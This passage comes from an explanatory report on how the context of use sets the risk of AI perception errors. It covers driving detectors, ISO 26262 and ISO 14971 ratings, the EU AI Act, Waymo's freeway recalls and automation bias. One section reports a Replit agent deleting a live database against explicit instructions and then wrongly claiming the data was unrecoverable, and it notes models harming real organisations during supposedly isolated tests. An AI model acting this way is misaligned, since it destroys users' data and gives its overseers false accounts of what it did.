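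Salay and colleagues assume that every such lapse ends in a crash, so they set the crash rate at 1. The product is 0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At ten frames a second, that is at most one crash in about 125 hours of driving, from this one scenario. The figure is a cautious upper limit for an academic detector with a single sensor, though it would be a terrible record for a real car. The method matters more than the figure because it shows which number to improve.

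### Working back from a target

We can also work back from the number of crashes people will accept to the number of errors the detector may make, as Oboril and colleagues do for German motorways. In 2019, drivers there had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres, or one per 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. Suppose an automated car must do better, with one severe collision per million hours.

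Their formula is simpler than the one by Salay and colleagues:

failure rate = rate of missed vehicles × share of time in a dangerous situation.

A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car is closing in on it and would reach it within 5 seconds. The researchers used drone recordings of motorway traffic to calculate the share of dangerous situations in each of three speed ranges.

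| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

Cars spend about a fifth of their time in a situation where a missed vehicle could cause a collision. (The text of the paper gives 0.176 for this total at one point, which is the figure for the middle speed range, but its results use 0.199.) The permitted rate of misses is then

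10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one miss in 200,000 hours. Only misses that could cause a severe collision count towards the limit. It is still a very demanding one. Traffic forgives four out of five such misses, so the detector may fail only five times as often as the car may crash.

Oboril and colleagues then tested PointPillars, the detector used in the study by Salay and colleagues, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. It made three potentially severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total, or 12.1 frames per hour of driving (the paper misprints this as 12.1 per second). Multiplying by 0.199 gives 2.4 failures an hour, or one every 0.4 hours. That rate would have to fall by a factor of more than two million to meet the target.

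Like the 125 hours, this figure is illustrative. Three misses are too few to give a precise rate. No large public set of motorway recordings existed for testing the detector, so the researchers used recordings made for other purposes. They also made the worst-case assumption that every missed vehicle was standing still and the car was driving at the speed limit. They expect a commercial car with several kinds of sensor to do much better. Still, no plausible correction for these weaknesses would close a gap of two million.

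### Errors that come together

Both calculations multiply probabilities as if the events were independent, but the conditions that cause errors often also make those errors more dangerous.

Suppose it rains one hour in ten. The detector misses 1 vehicle an hour in dry weather and 11 in the rain, so it misses 2 an hour on average. Dangerous situations take up 10 percent of the time in dry weather and 40 percent in the rain, because traffic keeps braking, so they take up 13 percent on average. Multiplying the averages gives 2 × 0.13, or 0.26 failures an hour. Calculating each kind of weather separately gives

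0.9 × 1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 11 × 0.40 = 0.53,

which is twice as many. In general, the true rate is the product of the averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The covariance can also be negative. Nearby vehicles are usually easier to detect than distant ones, so a detector may be at its best when a miss would matter most. Nobody can tell from the two averages which effect is stronger. The remedy is to calculate separately for each condition, as Salay and colleagues do for crowding and Oboril and colleagues do for speed, and to include the conditions in which the system is known to be fragile.

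The duration of an error matters too. Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, which ignores duration, as their own example shows. A detector that misses a vehicle for 500 consecutive frames out of 1,000 has the same error rate, 0.5, as one that misses it 100 times for 5 frames each. At ten frames a second, the long miss means the car fails to detect the vehicle for 50 seconds. The tracker in the example by Salay and colleagues would bridge all the short misses, because it keeps an object in memory for longer than 5 frames. Counting the three misses in the motorway example as three events instead of 17 frames changes the detector's failure rate from once in 0.4 hours to once in about 2.3 hours.

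The most serious problem is a cause that affects every frame at once. The figure of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for 14 or more misses is correct only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in another more likely. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails for unusual cars. If the detector doesn't recognise a low trailer in one frame, it probably won't recognise it in the next 54 either. In the extreme case, where it either finds a vehicle in all frames or misses it in all of them, the probability of a dangerous failure rises to the miss rate for a single frame, 0.067, which is almost 6,000 times higher.

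The truth lies somewhere in between, but even a few such vehicles can dominate the result. Suppose the detector never recognises one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and treats the others as the formula assumes. The probability of a dangerous failure is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00101,

about 88 times the original figure. Recall would barely change, since it would fall by a tenth of a percentage point at most.

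Robustness failures are especially likely to persist. A low sun blinds a car's camera for as long as the car drives towards it, whereas a random electrical glitch is usually gone by the next frame.

For the same reason, a second detector may help less than expected. If two detectors each miss 1 vehicle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle 1 time in 1,000,000. But if a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as heavy spray, both will miss the same vehicle at least 1 time in 10,000. The second detector then reduces misses by a factor of at most 10, instead of 1,000. Two detectors trained on the same pictures are likely to share many such causes, while a camera and a radar probably share fewer.

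### False alarms

A detector can also report an object that isn't there, and the car may brake for it. The people most at risk are then those in the vehicle behind, who never chose to rely on the detector.

Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of their motorway calculation because a severe collision would take an unlikely combination of events. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes hard braking for a full second leads to a severe collision only if the following vehicle is less than 20 metres behind, a gap of little more than half a second. Most false alarms are shorter than a second, and most drivers keep a larger gap.

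The omission is reasonable for brief glitches but less so for false alarms with a lasting cause. A metal bridge that shows up on radar as an obstacle may do so for several seconds, and for every car of that model that passes. The easiest way for developers to reduce misses is to make the detector more sensitive, but this creates more false alarms. Suppose that in every 1,000 hours, a more sensitive setting prevents 1 miss and adds 50 false alarms. If 20 percent of misses and 0.1 percent of false alarms are dangerous, the change prevents 0.2 dangerous failures and adds 0.05, so it is worth making. On a road where drivers follow so closely that 1 percent of false alarms are dangerous, it adds 0.5 dangerous failures, more than the 0.2 it prevents, and makes the car less safe.

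Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on the use. In driving, a miss is usually worse. When police search for a suspect by face, a false match may be worse, because it can lead them to arrest the wrong person.

### Refining the method

Oboril and Buerkle later worked with Popov, Strigini and others on *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), which drops the assumption that each frame is a new situation. It models a hazard, such as a braking vehicle ahead, as an event that begins, lasts for a random time and ends. The car may detect the hazard at once, detect it late or miss it. The model distinguishes driving above 54 km/h from slower driving, and intersections from the road between them.

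In one set of experiments by Popov and colleagues, the planner worked perfectly, but the car at first overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000. Over 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 1 in 1,000. The team then let the detector fail in only one kind of driving at a time. With the same probability of a miss, fast driving between intersections led to the most harm, followed by fast driving through them. The team recommends improving detection in fast driving between intersections first, a priority they could not have learned from an average miss rate.

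In another set of experiments, the detector was perfect and the planner sometimes failed. At the higher of two failure rates, the probability of a serious accident reached 1.2 percent, about 12 times as high as with the imperfect detector. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends above all on the planner. If so, the earlier motorway calculation left out most of the risk, because it excluded planning errors on the assumption that a formal safety rule would prevent them.

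But the comparison favours the detector. In the experiments with missed hazards, the car always detected the hazard after a short delay, and no accident could happen before then. A detector that misses a stopped lorry entirely would look much worse. The two failure rates are also measured differently, as the team acknowledges, one as a probability per hazard and the other as a rate over time. The model therefore gives good reason to include the planner but doesn't show which component matters more.

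Some newer driving systems have no separate detector. In these end-to-end systems, a single network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, so there may be no list of detected vehicles to compare with the real ones. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, instead degrades the system's input, as bad weather, image distortions or sensor failures would, and measures how close the resulting driving comes to an incident. Testers don't have to decide which errors are dangerous, because a benign error leaves the driving unchanged. But the result applies only to the situations tested, whereas a miss rate can be combined with new figures for exposure when the car moves to another city.

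Many risk assessments don't use measured rates. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) ranks the weaknesses of camera perception in automated driving and identifies lack of robustness as one of the most important. The researchers state that they based the risk levels on their own judgement rather than on incident data. Developers can use such a ranking to help decide what to investigate, but not to determine how many errors are too many.

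### Beyond driving

The same arithmetic applies beyond cars. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes this approach for any safety-critical system that contains a machine-learned classifier, including medical ones. The approach starts from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a hazard may occur, and requires the classifier's errors to stay within it. Kaindl and Kramer also object that two studies which claim to verify the safety of neural networks actually verify a kind of robustness. The objection is fair, because a proof of robustness does not establish how often a wrong output creates a hazard.

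Their proposal relies on a mathematical upper limit for a classifier's error on new data. In 2020 the available limits were still orders of magnitude away from measured errors, so developers could use them to compare models but could hardly use them to show that a model met a target.

The hospital from the beginning can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose 1 dictated note in 50 contains an insulin dose, and the staff overlook 1 wrong dose in 10. The hospital will accept one wrong injection per million notes. The speech recogniser may then get the dose wrong in at most

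10⁻⁶ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0005

of the notes that contain one, or 1 in 2,000. If the staff come to trust the software and overlook half of the wrong doses, the limit tightens to 1 in 10,000. Errors in the rest of the note don't count towards it, so the hospital would have to test the recogniser on insulin doses rather than on its overall word error rate.

If the ward with the loudest fan also prescribes the most insulin, a recogniser that meets the limit on average across the hospital could exceed it where most of the doses are prescribed. And if the fan makes the recogniser transcribe "eight" as "eighty" every time, a doctor who dictates the dose twice to be safe will get the same wrong number twice.

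## How the context of use sets the stakes

A wrong insulin dose in a patient's chart is dangerous because insulin can kill, doctors dictate doses every day, and a busy nurse may not question the number. Car engineers call these three factors severity, exposure and controllability. They rate each one under ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. They then use a table to convert the ratings into how strictly they must design and test the part that might fail.

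### From three ratings to one letter

Severity (S) is how badly the failure could hurt someone. S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 means severe injuries the victim will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that may well be fatal.

Exposure (E) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure could do harm. E4 covers situations that take up more than 10 percent of driving time, E3 those between 1 and 10 percent, and E2 those below 1 percent. E1 covers situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. For brief events, engineers can count occasions instead of time, and E4 then means the event happens on almost every drive.

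Controllability (C) is how likely someone is to still be able to avert the harm. A failure gets C1 if at least 99 percent of drivers, or of the other people involved, could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 percent could, and C3 if fewer than 90 percent could. A higher number therefore means the failure is harder to control.

Each scale also has a zero, for example for a failure that cannot injure anyone. A single zero means that the standard imposes no safety level at all. Otherwise the result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which calls only for ordinary quality management. The standard sets this out in a table with 36 entries, but adding the three digits gives the same answer:

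| S + E + C | Required level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

Addition works because most steps on the exposure and controllability scales are roughly tenfold. An E3 situation is about a tenth as common as an E4 one. At most 1 driver in 100 would be unable to control a C1 failure, while 1 in 10 may be unable to control a C2 failure. Adding steps therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the letter is a coarse version of the crash formula by Salay and colleagues.

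The failure rate is not part of the sum that sets the ASIL letter, because the letter determines how low that rate has to be. At ASIL D, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out at random, so the standard prescribes stricter design and testing methods for it instead of a rate.

### A missed pedestrian in three places

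Suppose a car drives itself while a person in the driver's seat supervises, and it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The supervisor can still prevent the collision if there is enough room to stop. The distance needed is

d = vt + v² / 2a,

where v is the speed, t is the time the supervisor takes to react and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second and hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), the car needs 46 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 3.3 metres from 10 km/h.

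On a busy city road with a limit of 70 km/h, the collision could easily kill the pedestrian (S3), people cross in front of the car on almost every drive (E4), and a supervisor who notices the error when the pedestrian is 40 metres away cannot stop in time (C3). In a car park at 10 km/h, the likely result is a bruise or a broken bone (S1), parking takes up a few percent of driving time (E3), and almost any supervisor can stop within a car's length (C1). On a fenced test track with nobody on foot, the car can't hit a pedestrian no matter how often its detector fails.

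| | City road, 70 km/h | Car park, 10 km/h | Fenced test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S1 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E3 | E0 |
| Controllability | C3 | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | does not apply |
| Required level | ASIL D | QM | none |

The detector and its error are the same in all three columns, but the required level runs from the strictest to none.

These ratings are illustrations, and another engineer could dispute them. The car park looks harmless only if the pedestrian is a healthy adult. A reversing car might kill a toddler (S3), and the supervisor might never see her (C3). Even if this situation is rare enough for E2, the sum is 8, which requires ASIL B. A car that drives in all three places must meet the highest level that any of them requires, so its maker cannot justify a weak detector because most of its errors happen in car parks. A lower level could be enough for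 a shuttle that never leaves the car park.

A developer could understate exposure by splitting a common situation, such as people crossing the road, into many rare ones, such as people crossing the road in fog at dusk near a school, each with a lower rating. ISO 26262 warns against this. It also tells engineers to ignore how many cars will carry the system, so a part gets the same letter in a hundred cars as in ten million. The letter therefore measures the danger from one car, not how many people a weakness shared by a whole fleet will hurt.

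Strictly, the ASIL letters apply only when something malfunctions. If the detector misses the pedestrian because the sun is low, the relevant standard is ISO 21448. Engineers applying that standard also consider severity and controllability, but they do not assign an ASIL.

### Judging controllability

Severity and exposure ratings can be based partly on accident records and traffic data. Controllability is harder to rate, because someone has to imagine how a driver, a pedestrian and a faulty car will move over the next few seconds. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgement. They collected 3,000 cases from real car projects, each rated by certified safety engineers, and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

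The models wrote plausible descriptions of who might be hurt but rated the risk poorly. Their ratings were scored with macro-F1, an average over the classes that runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common classes equally. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability. A crude program scored 0.145 on controllability, better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, though it considered little more than whether anyone was driving and the distance to the other road user.

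In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h towards a junction with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, which gives a sum of 8 and ASIL B. A model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3, which raised the level to ASIL D. A car needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 km/h by the formula above, so the engineers' rating looks right. The model's error would have wasted money without endangering anyone.

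Rating a case too low is worse than rating it too high, because a developer who trusted the rating would leave out safety requirements for parts that needed them. When the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the share of cases needing ASIL A, B or C that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent.

The low scores overstate how often the models were wrong, because macro-F1 gives heavy weight to mistakes in rare classes. The best combination of model and prompt gave the correct safety level in 53.3 percent of cases. All the cases also involved the same malfunction, a car that accelerates without a command. But two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 percent of their judgements, so trained people can do the task fairly consistently. Even the engineers' ratings depend on an assumption about how people behave. If the supervisor on the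 city road takes 3 seconds to react instead of 1, the stopping distance grows from 46 to 85 metres.

### The care home and the factory

The same three factors explain why the humanoid robot that McDermid and colleagues describe needs a force limit in a care home but a way to switch off its autonomy in a factory. The robot's arm might, for example, swing when it should stay still.

In the care home, exposure is high, a fall may be fatal, and a resident who walks with a frame can't jump out of the way. Nobody can reduce the exposure much, because the robot has to be close to residents to help them out of a chair. The limit on force reduces severity instead, and extra work on the control software makes the failure less frequent.

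A factory robot may have to lift heavy parts, and limiting its force would make it useless. But people need to come close only for maintenance, so a switch that turns off the robot's autonomy reduces their exposure to almost nothing, provided that workers can turn the autonomy back on only from a safe distance.

Neither safeguard would work well in the other building. If a developer certified the robot for the factory and then sold it to care homes, its safety procedure would protect maintenance workers but not residents.

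### Medicine and European law

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, which divides the probability of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂.

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. The maker considers severity separately.

In the hospital from the last calculation, one note in 50 contains an insulin dose, and the recogniser gets the dose wrong in 1 of 2,000 such notes, so P₁ is 1 in 100,000 for each note. If the staff overlook 1 wrong dose in 10, and half of the patients who receive a wrong dose come to harm, P₂ is 0.05, and the hospital should expect one injury in two million notes. If a clinic uses the same recogniser for patients who inject themselves at home, where people overlook half of the wrong doses, P₁ stays the same but P₂ rises to 0.25, and the clinic should expect one injury in 400,000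 notes. In the film studio, P₂ is practically zero.

Unlike the ASIL, this product includes the rate at which the system fails, so it is more informative when someone knows that rate but harder to use when nobody does, which is common with software. If a maker can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use that list to choose safeguards.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to judge the risk of AI models that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. The FDA would consider how much a model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence (model influence) and how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong (decision consequence).

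In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a mistake are both high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake would again have serious consequences, but the factory also tests sample vials independently, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is lower. A company can therefore reduce a model's risk without changing the model, by adding a second source of evidence, as long as the two don't fail together.

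The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by their *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes face-comparison software whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be, as when a phone unlocks. The same kind of software is high-risk if police use it to identify a stranger in a recording, and some uses in live video are illegal, with narrow exceptions. The list also includes ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and setting priorities among emergency patients.

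Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers may use backup plans and duplicate components, for example, to achieve this. They must also take measures against attacks, such as inputs designed to make the model fail. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval. Cars are largely exempt because they have their own approval rules.

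The EU AI Act has no counterpart to the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A system that ranks ten applicants a year falls into the same class as one that ranks ten million, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a figure for either. The legal class doesn't settle what is appropriate, so the provider still has to work out who could get hurt, how often, and whether anyone would notice.

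### What the system can do by itself

In all of these schemes, the stakes depend largely on what happens between the output and its effect. If a language model only answers questions, a person has to read the answer and act on it. An *agent*, a language model that can also take actions such as deleting files or paying bills, may produce the same wrong output and act on it within a second.

Suppose a model misreads a smudged invoice for 1,500 euros as 15,000. If the model only fills in a form, a clerk who remembers that this supplier never charges so much may catch the error. If the model can make payments, the error is more severe because it moves money, and harder to control because no one checks the payment before it goes out. The company can limit the damage by requiring approval for payments above 2,000 euros. The 15,000-euro payment would then be held for approval, though a smaller error,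 such as paying 2,000 euros instead of 1,500, would still get through.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it repeatedly not to change anything without permission. The agent also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

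A chatbot without access to the database could have ignored the same instruction and proposed the same command, but Lemkin would have had to run the command himself and would probably have noticed what it did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the database that developers experiment on from the live one. He also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Both changes reduce what the model can destroy when it ignores instructions, though they don't make it more likely to follow them.

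A system's powers also include what it can read and whom it can contact. The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was serious because the assistant could read so much. With access only to the hostile email, it would have had little to leak.

People can easily misjudge what a system has the power to affect. In 2026, AI models harmed real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated but were connected to live systems. The people who ran these tests had assessed the risk as if the models were isolated.

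Limiting an agent's powers has drawbacks, because an agent that needs approval for every step saves little work, and a person who approves hundreds of steps a day may stop reading them. In deciding which actions need approval, whether an action can be undone is often a better guide than how important it looks. An agent can reorganise a backed-up folder without approval, but a bank transfer to a stranger should be reviewed even if the sum is small.

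### Models without a fixed use

Unlike a speech recogniser, a large language model has no single task. Its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write birthday poems or to sort emergency calls, and so can't rate severity, exposure or controllability.

Car makers have a smaller version of this problem. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a *safety element out of context*, a part it designs before knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the car maker later checks whether they hold. McDermid and colleagues consider this difficult even for a motor. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could sit at each wheel, or on the rear axle and at both front wheels, or only at the rear. Losing a motor at one wheel could pull the car sideways, while losing a single motor on an axle would mostly slow it down. They found analysing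 all the possible layouts more complex than analysing one actual design.

A language model has more uses than anyone can list, whereas a motor has only a handful of layouts. The model's developer can still state assumptions about its use, for instance in a usage policy, but there may be no equivalent of the car maker that checks a motor supplier's assumptions. For example, OpenAI warned against using its speech recogniser Whisper in "high-risk domains", but the Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of clinicians used a transcription product built on it.

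Developers of the most capable models have concentrated on what a model could do, whoever uses it. McDermid and colleagues discuss an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which set thresholds for abilities such as helping people create biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or acquiring the resources to run more copies of the model. They argue that these abilities are not hazards in the engineering sense, because nobody can assess their risk or benefit outside a particular application. For example, a model that can acquire computing resources might use them to make pictures of cats, which wastes electricity, or to look for signs of cancer, which could save lives.

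The argument is convincing for everyday failures, because no test of a model in isolation can establish how much harm a wrong dose will do. It is weaker for a dangerous ability in a model that anyone can use, because the users will include the few people who want to do harm. A developer that releases such a model knows this much about the context, and can sensibly plan for those people without knowing what everyone else will do.

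Assessing the risk of everyday failures requires information from both a model's developer and the organization that uses it. If a hospital uses a model to transcribe dictation, the developer can measure how often the model makes errors in noise or after an irrelevant remark. The hospital knows how noisy its wards are, how often doctors dictate insulin doses, and who checks the notes. Neither can calculate the risk of an overdose alone, but they could do it together if the developer published error rates for each condition instead of one average.

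The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that follow. This places responsibility on the company that knows how the system will be used, though that company often has the least insight into the model.

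### Keeping the system out of trouble

If a failure is dangerous only in certain situations, the operator can prevent harm by keeping the system out of them, even without improving the system. For automated cars, the main tool for this is the *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is designed for. California requires companies to identify this domain before they can offer the public rides in driverless cars. In 2021, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Cruise to operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo, a sister company of Google, could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. Cruise's restrictions would reduce both the number of people its cars encountered and the force of any collision.

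Waymo later expanded its domain and began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes errors the cars made there. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way.

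Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Only the first is an error of perception. A car can detect every cone and still enter the lane because its planner gives something else higher priority, so a better detector would have solved at most part of the problem.

No one has reported injuries in these 13 entries, but all three ratings would be bad. A car at freeway speed can kill a road worker, cars on a freeway network regularly come across construction, and there is no driver to brake. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger in one of the May incidents who believed that he and his fiancée were going to die. He noticed the signs and lights and felt the car speed up, but recognizing the car's mistake didn't help him.

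Waymo again restricted freeway driving on 19 May, which stopped the exposure at once. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. The recall covered only vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Other vehicles did not count as defective, because the weakness could not lead them to drive among freeway workers.

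Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

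On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The restriction remains until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. It covers tests as well as passenger service, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* in The Straits Times. Waymo can still test the same software on the same freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel who can brake.

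Waymo then paused its freeway service in other states too, and on 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes. The company was still working on the remedy when Reuters reported the recall in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, published in The Straits Times. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The November entries show that Waymo resumed freeway driving before it had solved the problem. The June software may still have prevented many other entries, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. An operator who relies on a software fix has to trust its tests, which may not include the next odd arrangement of cones. A freeway ban keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes without relying on those tests.

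Banning the cars from every freeway is easier to enforce than banning them only from construction zones. Freeways stay in the same place on the map, so the operator can enforce the limit from an office. Construction zones move from night to night, and a car that fails to recognise one can't follow a rule to stay out of it. A limit on a system's use is only as dependable as the method for detecting when the system has reached it. Waymo could enter planned closures on its map in advance, and its operational changes in June dealt with these, but a map doesn't help when a crew puts out cones without notice.

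Floods raise the same difficulty. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto a flooded road, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month after cars entered flooded streets, CBS News reports. An operator can call its cars in when rain is forecast, but this also takes them off many streets that would have stayed dry. Since 2026 California's rules have allowed local officials to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

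Some situations that an AI system handles badly are too common to avoid. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and the company installed an update in late 2025 to stop them from doing so. Reuters reported that most of the violations under federal investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. Waymo could keep its cars off the streets at the beginning and end of the school day, but it would lose some of its busiest hours. The other recall it filed on 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly hid the officer from the car. Officers may be directing traffic at any junction after an accident or a power cut. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet.

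Restrictions can also move the danger elsewhere. A passenger who can't take the freeway may spend longer on city streets, where the car meets more pedestrians and cyclists, or may go by freeway with a human driver. Potter reports Waymo's own claim that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. These figures are averages over all its driverless miles, so they could be correct even if its cars were unusually dangerous near road works. If they are correct, the ban has made some passengers less safe while protecting road workers, who never chose to share a closed lane with a driverless car.

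## Whether people can catch a failure in time

The passenger whose Waymo drove into a closed freeway lane knew that something was wrong but couldn't stop the car. A specialist behind the wheel might have stopped it. Car engineers express this difference as a controllability rating, a single digit that stands for a chain of events. Examining each event in that chain helps in judging whether people will catch a failure in time.

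### Five steps to a recovery

After a failure, a person prevents the harm only if she does all of the following:

1. She notices that something is wrong.
2. She understands what is wrong.
3. She still has time to prevent the harm.
4. She has the authority and the means to act.
5. She acts correctly.

The pharmacist who telephoned the prescriber about a chemotherapy drug completed all five steps. Had any one step failed, the others would have been useless, so the probabilities multiply:

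P(recovery) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(time) × P(authority) × P(act correctly).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose a hospital plants errors in medication orders, and a pharmacist flags 90 percent of the errors. The test covers only the first of the five steps. On the ward, she also has to complete the other four, and she may notice fewer errors. The numbers below are invented.

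| Step | In the test | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the error | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Understands what is wrong | not tested | 0.95 |
| Still has time | not tested | 0.80 |
| Has the authority to hold the order | not tested | 0.90 |
| Acts correctly | not tested | 0.95 |
| Result | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Together, the last four steps mean that she prevents the harm from only 65 percent of the errors she notices, although none of them looks alarming on its own.

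The share of errors a reviewer catches can fall from 90 percent in a test to 58 percent on the ward without any loss of skill, if fewer of the errors on the ward are obvious. Suppose she catches 98 percent of obvious errors, such as a dose 300 times too large, and 18 percent of plausible ones, such as 75 mg of aspirin instead of 300 mg. If nine in ten of the errors planted in the test are obvious, she catches 90 percent of them (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18). If only half of the errors on the ward are obvious, she catches 58 percent (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.18).

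Real errors are also much rarer than planted ones. In the hospital example from the last section, the recogniser gets an insulin dose wrong in one note out of 100,000. A doctor who signs 50 notes a day will come across such an error about once every eight years (2,000 working days). She would probably read her 80,000th correct note less attentively than the notes in a test, where she knows there is something to find.

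### When the advice is wrong

People who work with an automated system tend to accept its suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, this bias leads clinicians to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

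Doctors who know about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

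The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in score on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

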